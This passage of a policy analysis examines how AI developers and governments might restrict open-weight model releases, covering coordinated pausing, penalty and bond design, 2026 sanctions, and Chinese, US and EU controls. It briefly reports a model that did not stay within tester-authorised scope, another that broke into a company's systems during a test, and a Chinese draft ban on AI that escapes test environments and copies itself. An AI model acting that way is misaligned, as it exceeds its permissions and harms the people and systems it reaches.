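The other three decisions were cautious. When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, it missed its own timetable for publishing but broke no promise to withhold, and it lost little by the delay. It probably lost much more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within the scope that testers had authorised. The decision fits OpenAI's policy of not deploying highly capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But it concerned hosted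 access, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to shelve it too.

Alibaba is the only one of the three companies reported to have withheld a leading model's weights. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, report that it launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without them. They also report that Tencent and Moonshot moved to weaken their models' offensive hacking abilities, after China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on exporting such technology. They give no explanation from Alibaba, which may have acted out of caution, to comply early with rules it expected, or to sell more hosted access. Since Alibaba is not known to have promised to withhold the weights, rivals can't judge from this decision whether it keeps its promises, and it could publish the weights later without breaking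 one.

Joint commitments by many companies have a mixed record. METR reports that 16 companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a policy. Nine of the 12 policies, including Meta's, set conditions for halting deployment, but Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models that year without a public assessment against its framework. None of the 12 companies was Chinese, so the comparison offers little evidence about most of the developers a release agreement would need. DeepSeek's policy came a year later and is still untested.

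### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, before most of these policies existed, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which one company's discovery would stop several companies at once. Their paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
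3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers study the ability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step addresses the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge, because a developer that pauses would not automatically fall behind its rivals. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, much like the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, they share an auditor and all pause if any one's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause.

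The game suggests that the second version would work only among patient developers with few close competitors outside the agreement. A common auditor would make failures harder to hide but could not force anyone to stop. Only the legal version gives developers a reason to pause that does not depend on what their rivals do. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

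Companies then mostly adopted separate policies. METR's comparison found nine elements that recur in them, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting. None of the nine is a duty to stop when another company's model fails a test. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's postponement both became public in November 2026, but nothing suggests that either company made its delay conditional on the other's. 刘 reports that at the end of that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed considering a speed limit on AI systems' improvement of their own successors. Three years after Alaga and Schuett, the companies still had no shared rule for when to stop.

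The scheme might work better for releasing weights than for training, because a release is much easier to see than a pause in research. Developers would also give up less, because they could continue their research and sell hosted access while they withheld the weights. If one model failed a test, the release of any other model with similar ability in that area would pause until testers had checked it.

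One weakness is that a pause would hurt some developers more than others. A developer that is far behind would lose little by holding back its model and might welcome a rule that also held back the leader. It could report a doubtful failure in order to trigger a pause. The agreement could guard against this by having the neutral evaluator reproduce the failure first, as it would with objections. Developers would also be reluctant to report genuine failures if doing so showed competitors that a valuable ability could be achieved. The evaluator could reduce this problem by naming only the risk area and the level of ability, not how the model reached it.

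## Penalties for a release that cannot be undone

No penalty can recall published weights, so a penalty helps only if the developer expects it and thinks it would lose more from it than it would gain from the release. The penalty needs to fall on the company that broke the agreement, because retaliating by publishing a second dangerous model would harm the public. The parties have to work out how large the penalty must be and how to collect it from a company that may have little money or a government that protects it.

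### How large the penalty has to be

As Becker (1974) argues in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay that first appeared in 1968, people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about average outcomes, a breach does not pay if

probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose publishing a withheld model would be worth $500 million to its developer. To deter publication, the penalty would have to exceed about $833 million if the chance of punishment is 60%, or about $526 million if it is 95%.

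Everyone can see a release, so the chance of punishment depends mostly on what happens afterwards. An arbitration panel might rule against the developer in 75% of cases, and the parties might collect the penalty in 80% of those, which gives the 60% chance of punishment. If collection were certain, the penalty could fall to $667 million. If clearer rules also raised the chance of a ruling against the developer from 75% to 95%, it could fall to $526 million.

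The penalty has to be this large partly because nobody can undo the release. If the parties could reverse it, a punished developer would also lose the $500 million gain, and an additional penalty of $333 million would deter it even at a 60% chance of punishment. Becker's formula assumes that offenders keep their gains even when they are punished, which fits a developer that has published its weights, because it keeps the users and the reputation.

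A penalty paid later also has to be larger. If the developer would pay two years after the release, and it values money a year away at 20% less than money now, the $833 million becomes about $1.3 billion. Only the developer knows how much it would gain from publishing, and some of the gain may not be financial. Its staff may believe strongly in open models, or its government may want the prestige. The parties should therefore base the penalty on the highest plausible gain.

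Becker also explains when the likelihood of a penalty deters more than its size. A 95% chance of losing $526 million and a 60% chance of losing $833 million cost about the same on average, but the first will deter a company more if it likes taking risks. A start-up that will probably fail without a hit may be such a company. The second would deter a large, cautious company more.

### What the largest EU fine would deter

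Fines under the EU's AI Act can fall far short of these sums. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined at most €60 million. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

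| Worldwide turnover | Highest possible fine | Largest gain it deters at a 60% chance | Largest gain it deters at a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €9 million | €14 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €36 million | €57 million |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €540 million | €855 million |

If the chance of punishment is 60%, only a company with a turnover of at least about €28 billion could face a fine large enough to deter a release that would earn it €500 million. The ceiling also depends on the previous year's turnover, which may be tiny for a young company before its first major release. The fine applies to breaches of the Act, so a company that broke a private agreement would face it only if the release also broke the Act.

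### Developers that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains why raising a penalty eventually stops adding deterrence. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. A developer with $200 million would publish for a gain of $500 million even if punishment were certain, and raising the penalty from $1 billion to $10 billion would make no difference. A developer with $600 million could be deterred only if the chance of punishment were above 83%.

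Heavy fines cannot make up for a low chance of punishment when the offender does not have the money to pay them. This rules out a method of enforcement that Becker discusses, in which a government saves money by catching few offenders and fining those few very heavily, on the assumption that offenders care only about the average penalty.

One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out parties with little money. That would be a serious problem for a release agreement, because a developer that could not join would be free to publish. In the earlier paper, Shavell also considers making related parties liable, which works best if they have money and can control the company. A parent company or an investor with seats on the board could guarantee the penalty, and would then have a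 reason to stop a release that broke the agreement.

The threat of prison can deter executives even if their company cannot pay a fine. Only governments can impose criminal penalties, and neither China nor the United States is likely to extradite its own executives to the other.

### Why a threat to punish later is hard to believe

Punishing a developer after it publishes the weights cannot undo the release and may hurt whoever imposes the penalty. A cloud company that cuts off the developer loses a customer, and a government that blocks a foreign company's products may face retaliation. The parties would therefore have little reason to carry out the penalties they had announced. Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" describes a similar problem, in which a government says it will not build levees to protect houses on a flood plain but builds them once the houses are there.

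The threat of a fine is more credible than most threats of punishment. Becker notes that a fine gives others about as much as it takes from the offender, whereas imprisonment hurts both the offender and others. The parties to a release agreement would rather receive money than lose a customer, but a developer in another country might refuse to pay.

Punishers who expect to face the same choice again also have a reason to follow through, because leniency would encourage the next developer to break the agreement. This probably has some influence on a government that deals with dozens of companies. It has less on a group of four or five developers, who would be under pressure to forgive. If the parties arrange the penalty in advance, they don't have to rely on anyone's willingness to punish later.

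### Bonds held in escrow

A developer could post a bond when it joins the agreement and lose it if it publishes a forbidden model. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) compares such pledges to hostages. It distinguishes commitments, which the parties make to each other to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival. Bonds from every developer would be commitments. They would also help the parties judge each other, because a developer planning to publish a forbidden model would try to avoid posting one.

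In an escrow arrangement, a neutral bank would hold the bond. If a file with the same hash as a withheld model appeared in public, the bank would pay out the bond after a few days unless the arbitration panel told it to wait. Since a trivial edit changes the hash, the testers would also have to check whether any suspicious model was derived from a withheld one.

Posting a bond costs the developer the extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If the developer could earn 5 percentage points a year more than the escrow account pays, an $833 million bond costs about $42 million a year and a $526 million bond about $26 million. Clear rules and automatic payment would therefore save each developer about $15 million a year. The bond could also shrink as the model ages. If the gain from publishing halves every six months, a $526 million bond could fall to about $132 million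 after a year.

Mistaken penalties make bonds less effective. Suppose a developer that keeps its promise still has a 5% chance of losing the bond, perhaps because thieves publish the weights and the panel blames the developer. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of losing the bond by only 55 percentage points, from 5% to 60%, so the bond has to be $909 million instead of $833 million.

The parties would also have to agree on where to keep the money and who receives it after a breach. The US government could freeze an account in New York, and the Chinese government could pressure a bank in Hong Kong, so a third country seems best. The money should go to a fund that pays for software repairs or compensates victims. If it went to rival developers, they would profit from accusing each other.

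Few start-ups could post half a billion dollars. They could pay part of their income from hosted access into escrow, but this is slow. A company that earned $1 billion a year and set aside 20% would have only $200 million in the account after a year.

### Losing chips, cloud service or market access

A developer with little cash may still depend heavily on other companies for computing power. Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). That would be a heavy penalty however little money Moonshot had. It would also delay another breach, because a developer can't train its next model without computing power. Becker notes that imprisonment likewise reduces crime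 partly because people cannot commit offences while in prison.

| What the developer would lose | Who would have to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its bond | The bank holding it | Small developers cannot afford one |
| Cloud service | Data centre operators | Some developers have their own chips |
| New chips | Chip makers and their governments | Domestic chips may replace them |
| Shared tests and research | The neutral evaluator | Worth little to a leading developer |
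| Customers in a country | That country's government | People there can still download the model |

Each cloud operator could make the loss of service automatic by putting a clause in its contract that ends service a set number of days after the panel finds a breach. An operator could still ignore the clause to keep a good customer, so the contract should give the neutral evaluator the right to enforce it. The operator could also post a small bond of its own.

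Cutting off foreign chips would hurt some developers much more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, threats to cut off foreign chips will be much less effective.

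A ban on a developer's products is hard to sustain because it also hurts local customers. ComplexDiscovery reports that in July 2026 nearly 200 start-ups urged the Trump administration not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise small companies' costs. An evaluator that stopped sharing findings about software flaws would also hurt bystanders, so it should withhold test questions and early results instead.

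### Leaks as a defence

Holding a developer responsible for every leak, however it happened, is meant to stop it from staging one. But Shavell's analysis suggests that this rule may do little to make companies with few assets careful.

Suppose the penalty for a leak is $1 billion, but a developer has only $50 million. An $8 million security programme would cut the chance of a leak from 20% to 10%. If the developer must pay for any leak, whatever precautions it took, the programme lowers its expected penalty by only $5 million (10% of $50 million), so the developer does not buy it. If the agreement excuses developers that ran the programme, buying it removes the whole expected penalty of $10 million, so the developer buys it. A company that could pay the full $1 billion would buy the programme under either rule.

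If careful developers are excused, a dishonest one could run the programme and stage a leak anyway. Combining a penalty for any leak with an extra penalty for proven staging would reduce this problem. Suppose a staged leak would be worth $300 million to the developer, less than an open launch, and the panel could prove the staging 30% of the time. An extra penalty of $500 million for proven staging would cost the developer $150 million on average. To cancel the rest of the gain, the agreement would need to take another $150 million after any leak, including a genuine theft.

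Developers could insure themselves against theft, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their security. A developer that staged a theft might also try to claim on the policy, so the insurer should pay only after the panel has ruled out staging.

### Deterring a second breach

A developer that loses everything for its first breach has no further penalty to deter it from a second. It could publish its next model, or add the training code and an unfiltered version of the first one. If the developer gained $500 million from each release and had a 95% chance of being punished, deterring each release would take a penalty of about $526 million, so the developer would have to post about $1.05 billion to cover two.

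For developers that cannot afford this, temporary penalties are more useful than permanent ones. A company that could get its cloud service back by keeping the agreement for a year would have a reason to comply. If the ban were permanent, it would have a reason to find other suppliers and publish whatever it liked.

The parties might also return part of the bond to a developer that reports its breach at once and helps defenders prepare, but they would then have to set a larger bond. If a developer could recover 10%, the bond would need to be $585 million for it to still lose $526 million.

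### Harm done by other people with the weights

Governments could make developers liable for attacks that other people carry out with their models. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million from a release that has a 10% chance of leading to attacks that cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not publish. But a company with only $200 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $20 million and it would still publish.

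Victims would also have to show that the attacker used that model and could not have done the same with another. If a court blamed the developer for a tenth of the harm, even a rich company would expect to pay only $100 million. Attackers are often impossible to find or have no money, so victims would have good reason to sue the developer, perhaps years later.

Shavell argues that making another party liable reduces risk to the extent that the liable party can control whoever causes the harm. An open-weight developer cannot control users after release, so liability can affect only what the developer does before publishing the weights. Compulsory insurance could make the developer bear the cost before it publishes. A fair premium for the release in the example would be $1 billion, so the developer would not publish.

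Insurance can make companies careless, though. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its staff, the company has less reason to train them. An insurer would have the same difficulty judging a developer's safety testing, and would have little past experience to use in pricing a rare disaster. Liability therefore seems best added to a fixed penalty for the breach, which the developer owes as soon as it publishes the weights. Paying the penalty should not protect the developer from victims' claims.

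### When rivals punish one company together

Competition law is a particular problem for joint punishment. When several companies agree to stop dealing with another, regulators may treat the agreement as a boycott, even if the companies have a respectable reason. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were stopping unfair copying, but the Court did not accept this as a justification.

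Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also build their own AI models. If they jointly cut off Moonshot, they would appear to be removing a competitor. A bond is safer, because the developer agrees to it in advance and a neutral bank collects it. The other penalties would be easier to defend if an independent panel decided on each breach and the rules limited how long the penalty lasted. Even then, the parties would be wise to get approval from competition authorities in the United States, the EU and China before relying on these penalties.

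### Sanctions threats in 2026

American officials repeatedly considered trade penalties against Chinese open-weight developers in 2026, mainly through the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology such as advanced chips. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration had considered using the list to address risks from open-source models, which is the closest it came to penalising release itself.

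In June, the US administration did not blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, although a panel of government agencies had approved the move. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

The most public threat came on 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning and blacklisting Moonshot, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The same day, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model (training K3 on its answers) without permission and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips.

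Moonshot had already denied distillation, and China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, five days after the threat of sanctions. This is weak evidence about whether sanctions can deter a release, because the threat concerned how Moonshot had built the model, and withholding the weights would not have answered the accusation.

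The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to American chips. But Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official described the talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary. By mid-October, the United States had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

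In November, the US government took stronger action for a different reason. From 19 November, American chip suppliers needed permission to sell advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List. It cited the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

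Alibaba denied diverting any chips and said it would challenge the listing. It had some reason for confidence. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that a US judge had blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on the company in October. If a court might cancel a penalty, the chance of punishment in Becker's condition is lower, so the penalty has to be larger to deter.

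Experts also disagree about how much the listings will hurt the listed companies. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who says the listings will have almost no effect on Megaspeed, one of those companies, because they lack a designation that extends the controls to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware disagrees because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips.

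Chinese developers face the same limits under the November measures whether or not they publish their weights, so the measures give them no reason to withhold their best models. The measures also leave Washington with less to threaten, because it has already cut off computing power that it could otherwise have withdrawn after a breach.

The Commerce Department will decide case by case whether to license data centres to keep serving Chinese customers, and some operators need permission by 17 February 2027. It could grant permission only for customers that had joined a release agreement and kept to it. Developers would then gain computing power by signing and lose it by publishing a model the agreement forbids. Members of Congress who welcomed the new rule would probably object to giving Chinese companies more computing power, and Beijing might object to Washington deciding who had kept the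 agreement.

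## Government control over release

Unlike rival developers and arbitrators, governments can require a developer to get permission before it publishes weights, and can prosecute its executives if it publishes without permission. That would address the main weakness of the pledges and penalties described so far, which is that a developer can break its promise and face the consequences later. China has come closest to such a requirement, but so far companies only have to register their exports. Its licensing rules are still a draft and would let most open-weight models through. American review is voluntary, and the European Union mostly acts after a model is on the market.

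| Question | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in force? | Registration before export, since 16 October 2026. The bans and licences are a draft | A voluntary review under an executive order of 2 June 2026 | Binding duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Who decides? | The Ministry of Commerce | The developer | The European Commission |
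| When? | Before publication | Up to 30 days before launch | Usually after publication |
| Does it cover open weights? | Yes, but most would get an automatic licence | Apparently not | Yes, and the largest models get no open-source relief |
| Does a release abroad escape it? | Yes, unless the technology comes from China | Yes | Not legally, if the developer offers the model in the EU |

### China's draft export controls

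On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that 23 of them concern AI. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

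The ban that matters most for open weights concerns AI that attacks computer systems. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes it as covering AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. The main licensing rule covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

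- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading level", meaning among the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, usage or some other measure.

Publishing the weights of such a model would count as an export. China's Ministry of Commerce lists open-sourcing AI among the exports that would get an automatic licence, so a developer could go ahead as soon as it reported the release. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so they would apply only when the developer first published the weights, not each time someone abroad downloaded them.

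The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and websites, but that deploying one overseas would need a licence. A developer that could not get a licence could therefore still earn money abroad from the model, which would make withholding the weights much less costly.

The proposal was still a draft on 17 November, when Jincheng Tongda & Neal published its analysis, but since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. These exports include licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which Beijing had required registration while the list was still a draft, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

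Registration has not held up releases so far. On 22 October, six days after the requirement began, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed their open-source releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although at 2.8 trillion parameters it is well above the proposed size limit.

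### A formality or a veto

Colville asks whether automatic licences will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control Chinese open-weight models. Beijing has good reasons to keep them a formality. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that open weights help China hedge against American chip restrictions, build a market for its own chips and spread its technical standards in developing countries. According to the same article, Beijing may still introduce tiers of control to manage the security risks.

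The draft probably gives the government less new power than it seems to. Webster (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) points out that the government could already stop a release by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since they already monitor the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might.

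Under the draft, the government would routinely learn of a release before it happens. A release agreement also needs this advance notice, because testers can't examine a model they don't know about. If Beijing later decided to enforce an agreement, it could make the licence depend on a test report instead of granting it automatically. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke similarly argues that China is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

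The proposed ban on attack tools is closer to a veto, because a developer cannot get a licence for a banned export. It is unclear how many ordinary models the ban would cover. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that it refers to attacks on sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that officials may ask whether the technology is mainly meant for such uses. AI that helps to find software flaws would need a licence instead. A general model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3, could plausibly fall under either the ban or the licence requirement.

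Some developers seem unwilling to take the risk, judging by the reduced hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4. The companies may also have been reacting to real misuse. Ding and Anderson report that in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

The conditions for a licence are poor measures of danger, because a model's size and rank are weak indicators of what it can do for an attacker. According to ChinaTalk, no DeepSeek model exceeds 2 trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations by 20 October. A developer could also design a model to stay just below the size limit. The rankings cover safety as well as performance, so a model could need a licence because it is one of the safest in the world. ChinaTalk concludes that this part of the draft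 mainly protects intellectual property. It also gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rule takes effect, which is the opposite of what a release agreement is meant to achieve.

Moving abroad would not reliably free a company from the rules. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review, according to ChinaTalk. Under the new system, putting Chinese technology under foreign control would require registration. But the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so the rules might not cover a model that a Chinese company trained and stored entirely in overseas data centres. Amazon and Mistral are outside the system altogether.

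### Voluntary review in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to develop classified tests that identify the most capable models. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before launch. ComplexDiscovery reports that the order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence or advance clearance for a release. The developer therefore decides whether to take part and, unless officials find another legal tool, whether to publish.

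Thirty days would be a useful review period for open-weight models, more than twice as long as the windows that Moonshot and Z.ai allowed before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. But the US government's review apparently excludes open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which found that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from scrutiny because its weights would be public. The exemption is backwards, since a company can still fix or withdraw a hosted model after a review misses something but can't recall published weights.

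MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls against a company that refuses. It had already used them on Anthropic, a developer of closed models. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin had listed the order's withdrawal by 6 July.

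The Anthropic order shows that the US government can act quickly against a particular model. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because Anthropic still controlled the models and could block individual users. To get the same result for an open-weight model, officials would have to know the release was coming and act before the developer published the weights. An exemption from review makes it less likely that they would know.

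On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its commitments cover how a company supervises itself, so they would not stop it from publishing weights, though an independent auditor might make a reckless release more embarrassing. The signatories do not include Amazon, which develops Ergo, or any Chinese developer.

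MacCarthy would go much further and ban any model, open or closed, that fails its safety assessment. He accepts that some people would still obtain banned weights, but points out that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material without expecting perfect compliance. Most people would look for a model on Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

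MacCarthy is probably right that a ban would keep most companies and casual users away. It would also have more effect on the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run a file of several terabytes. It would be much less effective against the people a threshold is meant to stop, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who could use torrents and foreign data centres. MacCarthy sees offshore companies and facilities as the real enforcement problem and wants international cooperation to deal with it.

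### The European Union's power over market access

The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk (broadly, a danger of large-scale harm), restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model, or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

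ComplexDiscovery explains that the Act exempts developers of open-weight models from two of its four basic duties if they use a free and open-source licence. They don't have to write technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it and reduce any risks found, whatever the licence.

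The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the Chinese draft. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. They would count as systemic risks under the EU's rules but fall well below the Chinese limit. The Commission is reviewing its threshold, so the difference could shrink.

The European system is weakest on timing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. But it can publish without the Commission's approval, and an evaluation could take longer than the 12 days between the announcement and release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A late order can still work for a hosted model, because the developer can close the service to European users. The Commission also has the legal power to recall an open-weight model. The developer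 could then take down its own page, and European businesses would have to find another model, but the copies already downloaded would remain.

The Act applies to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market, including by offering a public download. A developer could exclude Europeans in its licence, but that would not stop them from downloading the files. The Commission's influence depends on what the developer would lose in Europe. Mistral is based there and could hardly ignore an order. A Chinese start-up with little European revenue might ignore one, because even the largest fine would be hard to collect from it.

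### The companies' case against control

The companies' main statement against such control is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July. It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. A later copy lists more than 250, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Many signatories have commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models, and venture capital firms invest in start-ups that cannot afford the best closed models.

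The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They want protections based on demonstrated harms rather than on an assumption that closed models are safer.

If only the United States restricts release, it could drive innovation overseas, because Chinese developers already publish stronger models than American ones. This is a reason for countries to restrict release jointly rather than not at all. The demand for demonstrated harm is a less convincing objection, because a restriction imposed after an attack cannot recall the model the attackers used. The public tests of gpt-oss show that developers can measure a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt, so a government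 could base restrictions on test results.

The signatories' other main argument is that if only a few companies control advanced AI, a fault or break-in at one of them affects everyone who depends on it, customers have less choice, and outsiders cannot see what has gone wrong. This argument deserves weight because the July attack on Hugging Face began with OpenAI's closed models, and closed models' safeguards then hindered the company's own investigators.

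Government control could concentrate power further, because officials would decide which models the public may have and could block inconvenient models as well as dangerous ones. The Chinese draft shows how easily such control can extend beyond safety. Colville's list of controlled technologies includes tools for detecting deepfakes and systems that translate languages spoken in China. Nobody could use a deepfake detector to attack a power grid, and people outside China might need one to recognise propaganda.

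These objections are strongest against a general ban, which few people on the other side support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to the letter that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells only hosted access and competes with cheap open-weight models. But a law that delayed or blocked the release of only the few models above a published threshold would preserve most of the benefits the letter describes.

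Unlike a private agreement, a law would bind every developer in the country, so no company would lose users to a domestic rival by being careful. Companies that delay a release because the law requires it are also much less likely to be accused of acting as a cartel. To limit abuse, the law could name the dangerous abilities it covers, let the developer appeal to a court and make each hold expire unless officials justify it again.

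### What one government can achieve alone

Raschka's December figures allow a rough estimate of how much each government could do without the other. They put Ergo 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Washington would have had almost no effect on attackers by stopping Ergo. If Beijing had stopped Kimi K3.1 Pro and every comparable Chinese model, the best alternative might have been Ergo, delaying attackers by about three months. These figures measure general ability, and the gap in hacking ability may be larger or smaller.

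This gives China most of the influence over open weights and the United States a reason to negotiate for it. MacCarthy thinks the United States weakens its position by exempting open-weight models from its own review. If it required every model on the American market to meet the same safety rules, it could offer China something in return for cooperation. But Hedlin's worry still applies, because China might see such a rule as a trade barrier presented as a safety measure.

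The talks between the two governments do not seem to have covered this subject. Chan reports progress on AI safety and governance, and on a mechanism for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but does not mention open weights. The Ministry of Commerce came closest on 16 October, when it said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. It was explaining its own export rules at the time and was not offering to restrict releases jointly.

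The notification mechanism could be a modest first step. If an attack used a published model, the developer's home government could help identify the version and warn hosting platforms. The two sides could later add advance notice of any release that their own tests had flagged. Beijing already collects some of this information through its registration system, but Washington would first have to ask its open-weight developers for it.

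## Nuclear test bans as a precedent

Governments have tried to ban nuclear tests since the 1950s. Monitors usually detect a large test within hours, but by then the tester has gained knowledge that no penalty can take away, and a test in the open air has also spread radioactive fallout. A release agreement would face much the same problem once weights were published. Over four decades, governments tried an informal pause, a ban on some kinds of test, a limit on the size of tests and finally a complete ban.

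### A pause without inspectors, 1958 to 1961

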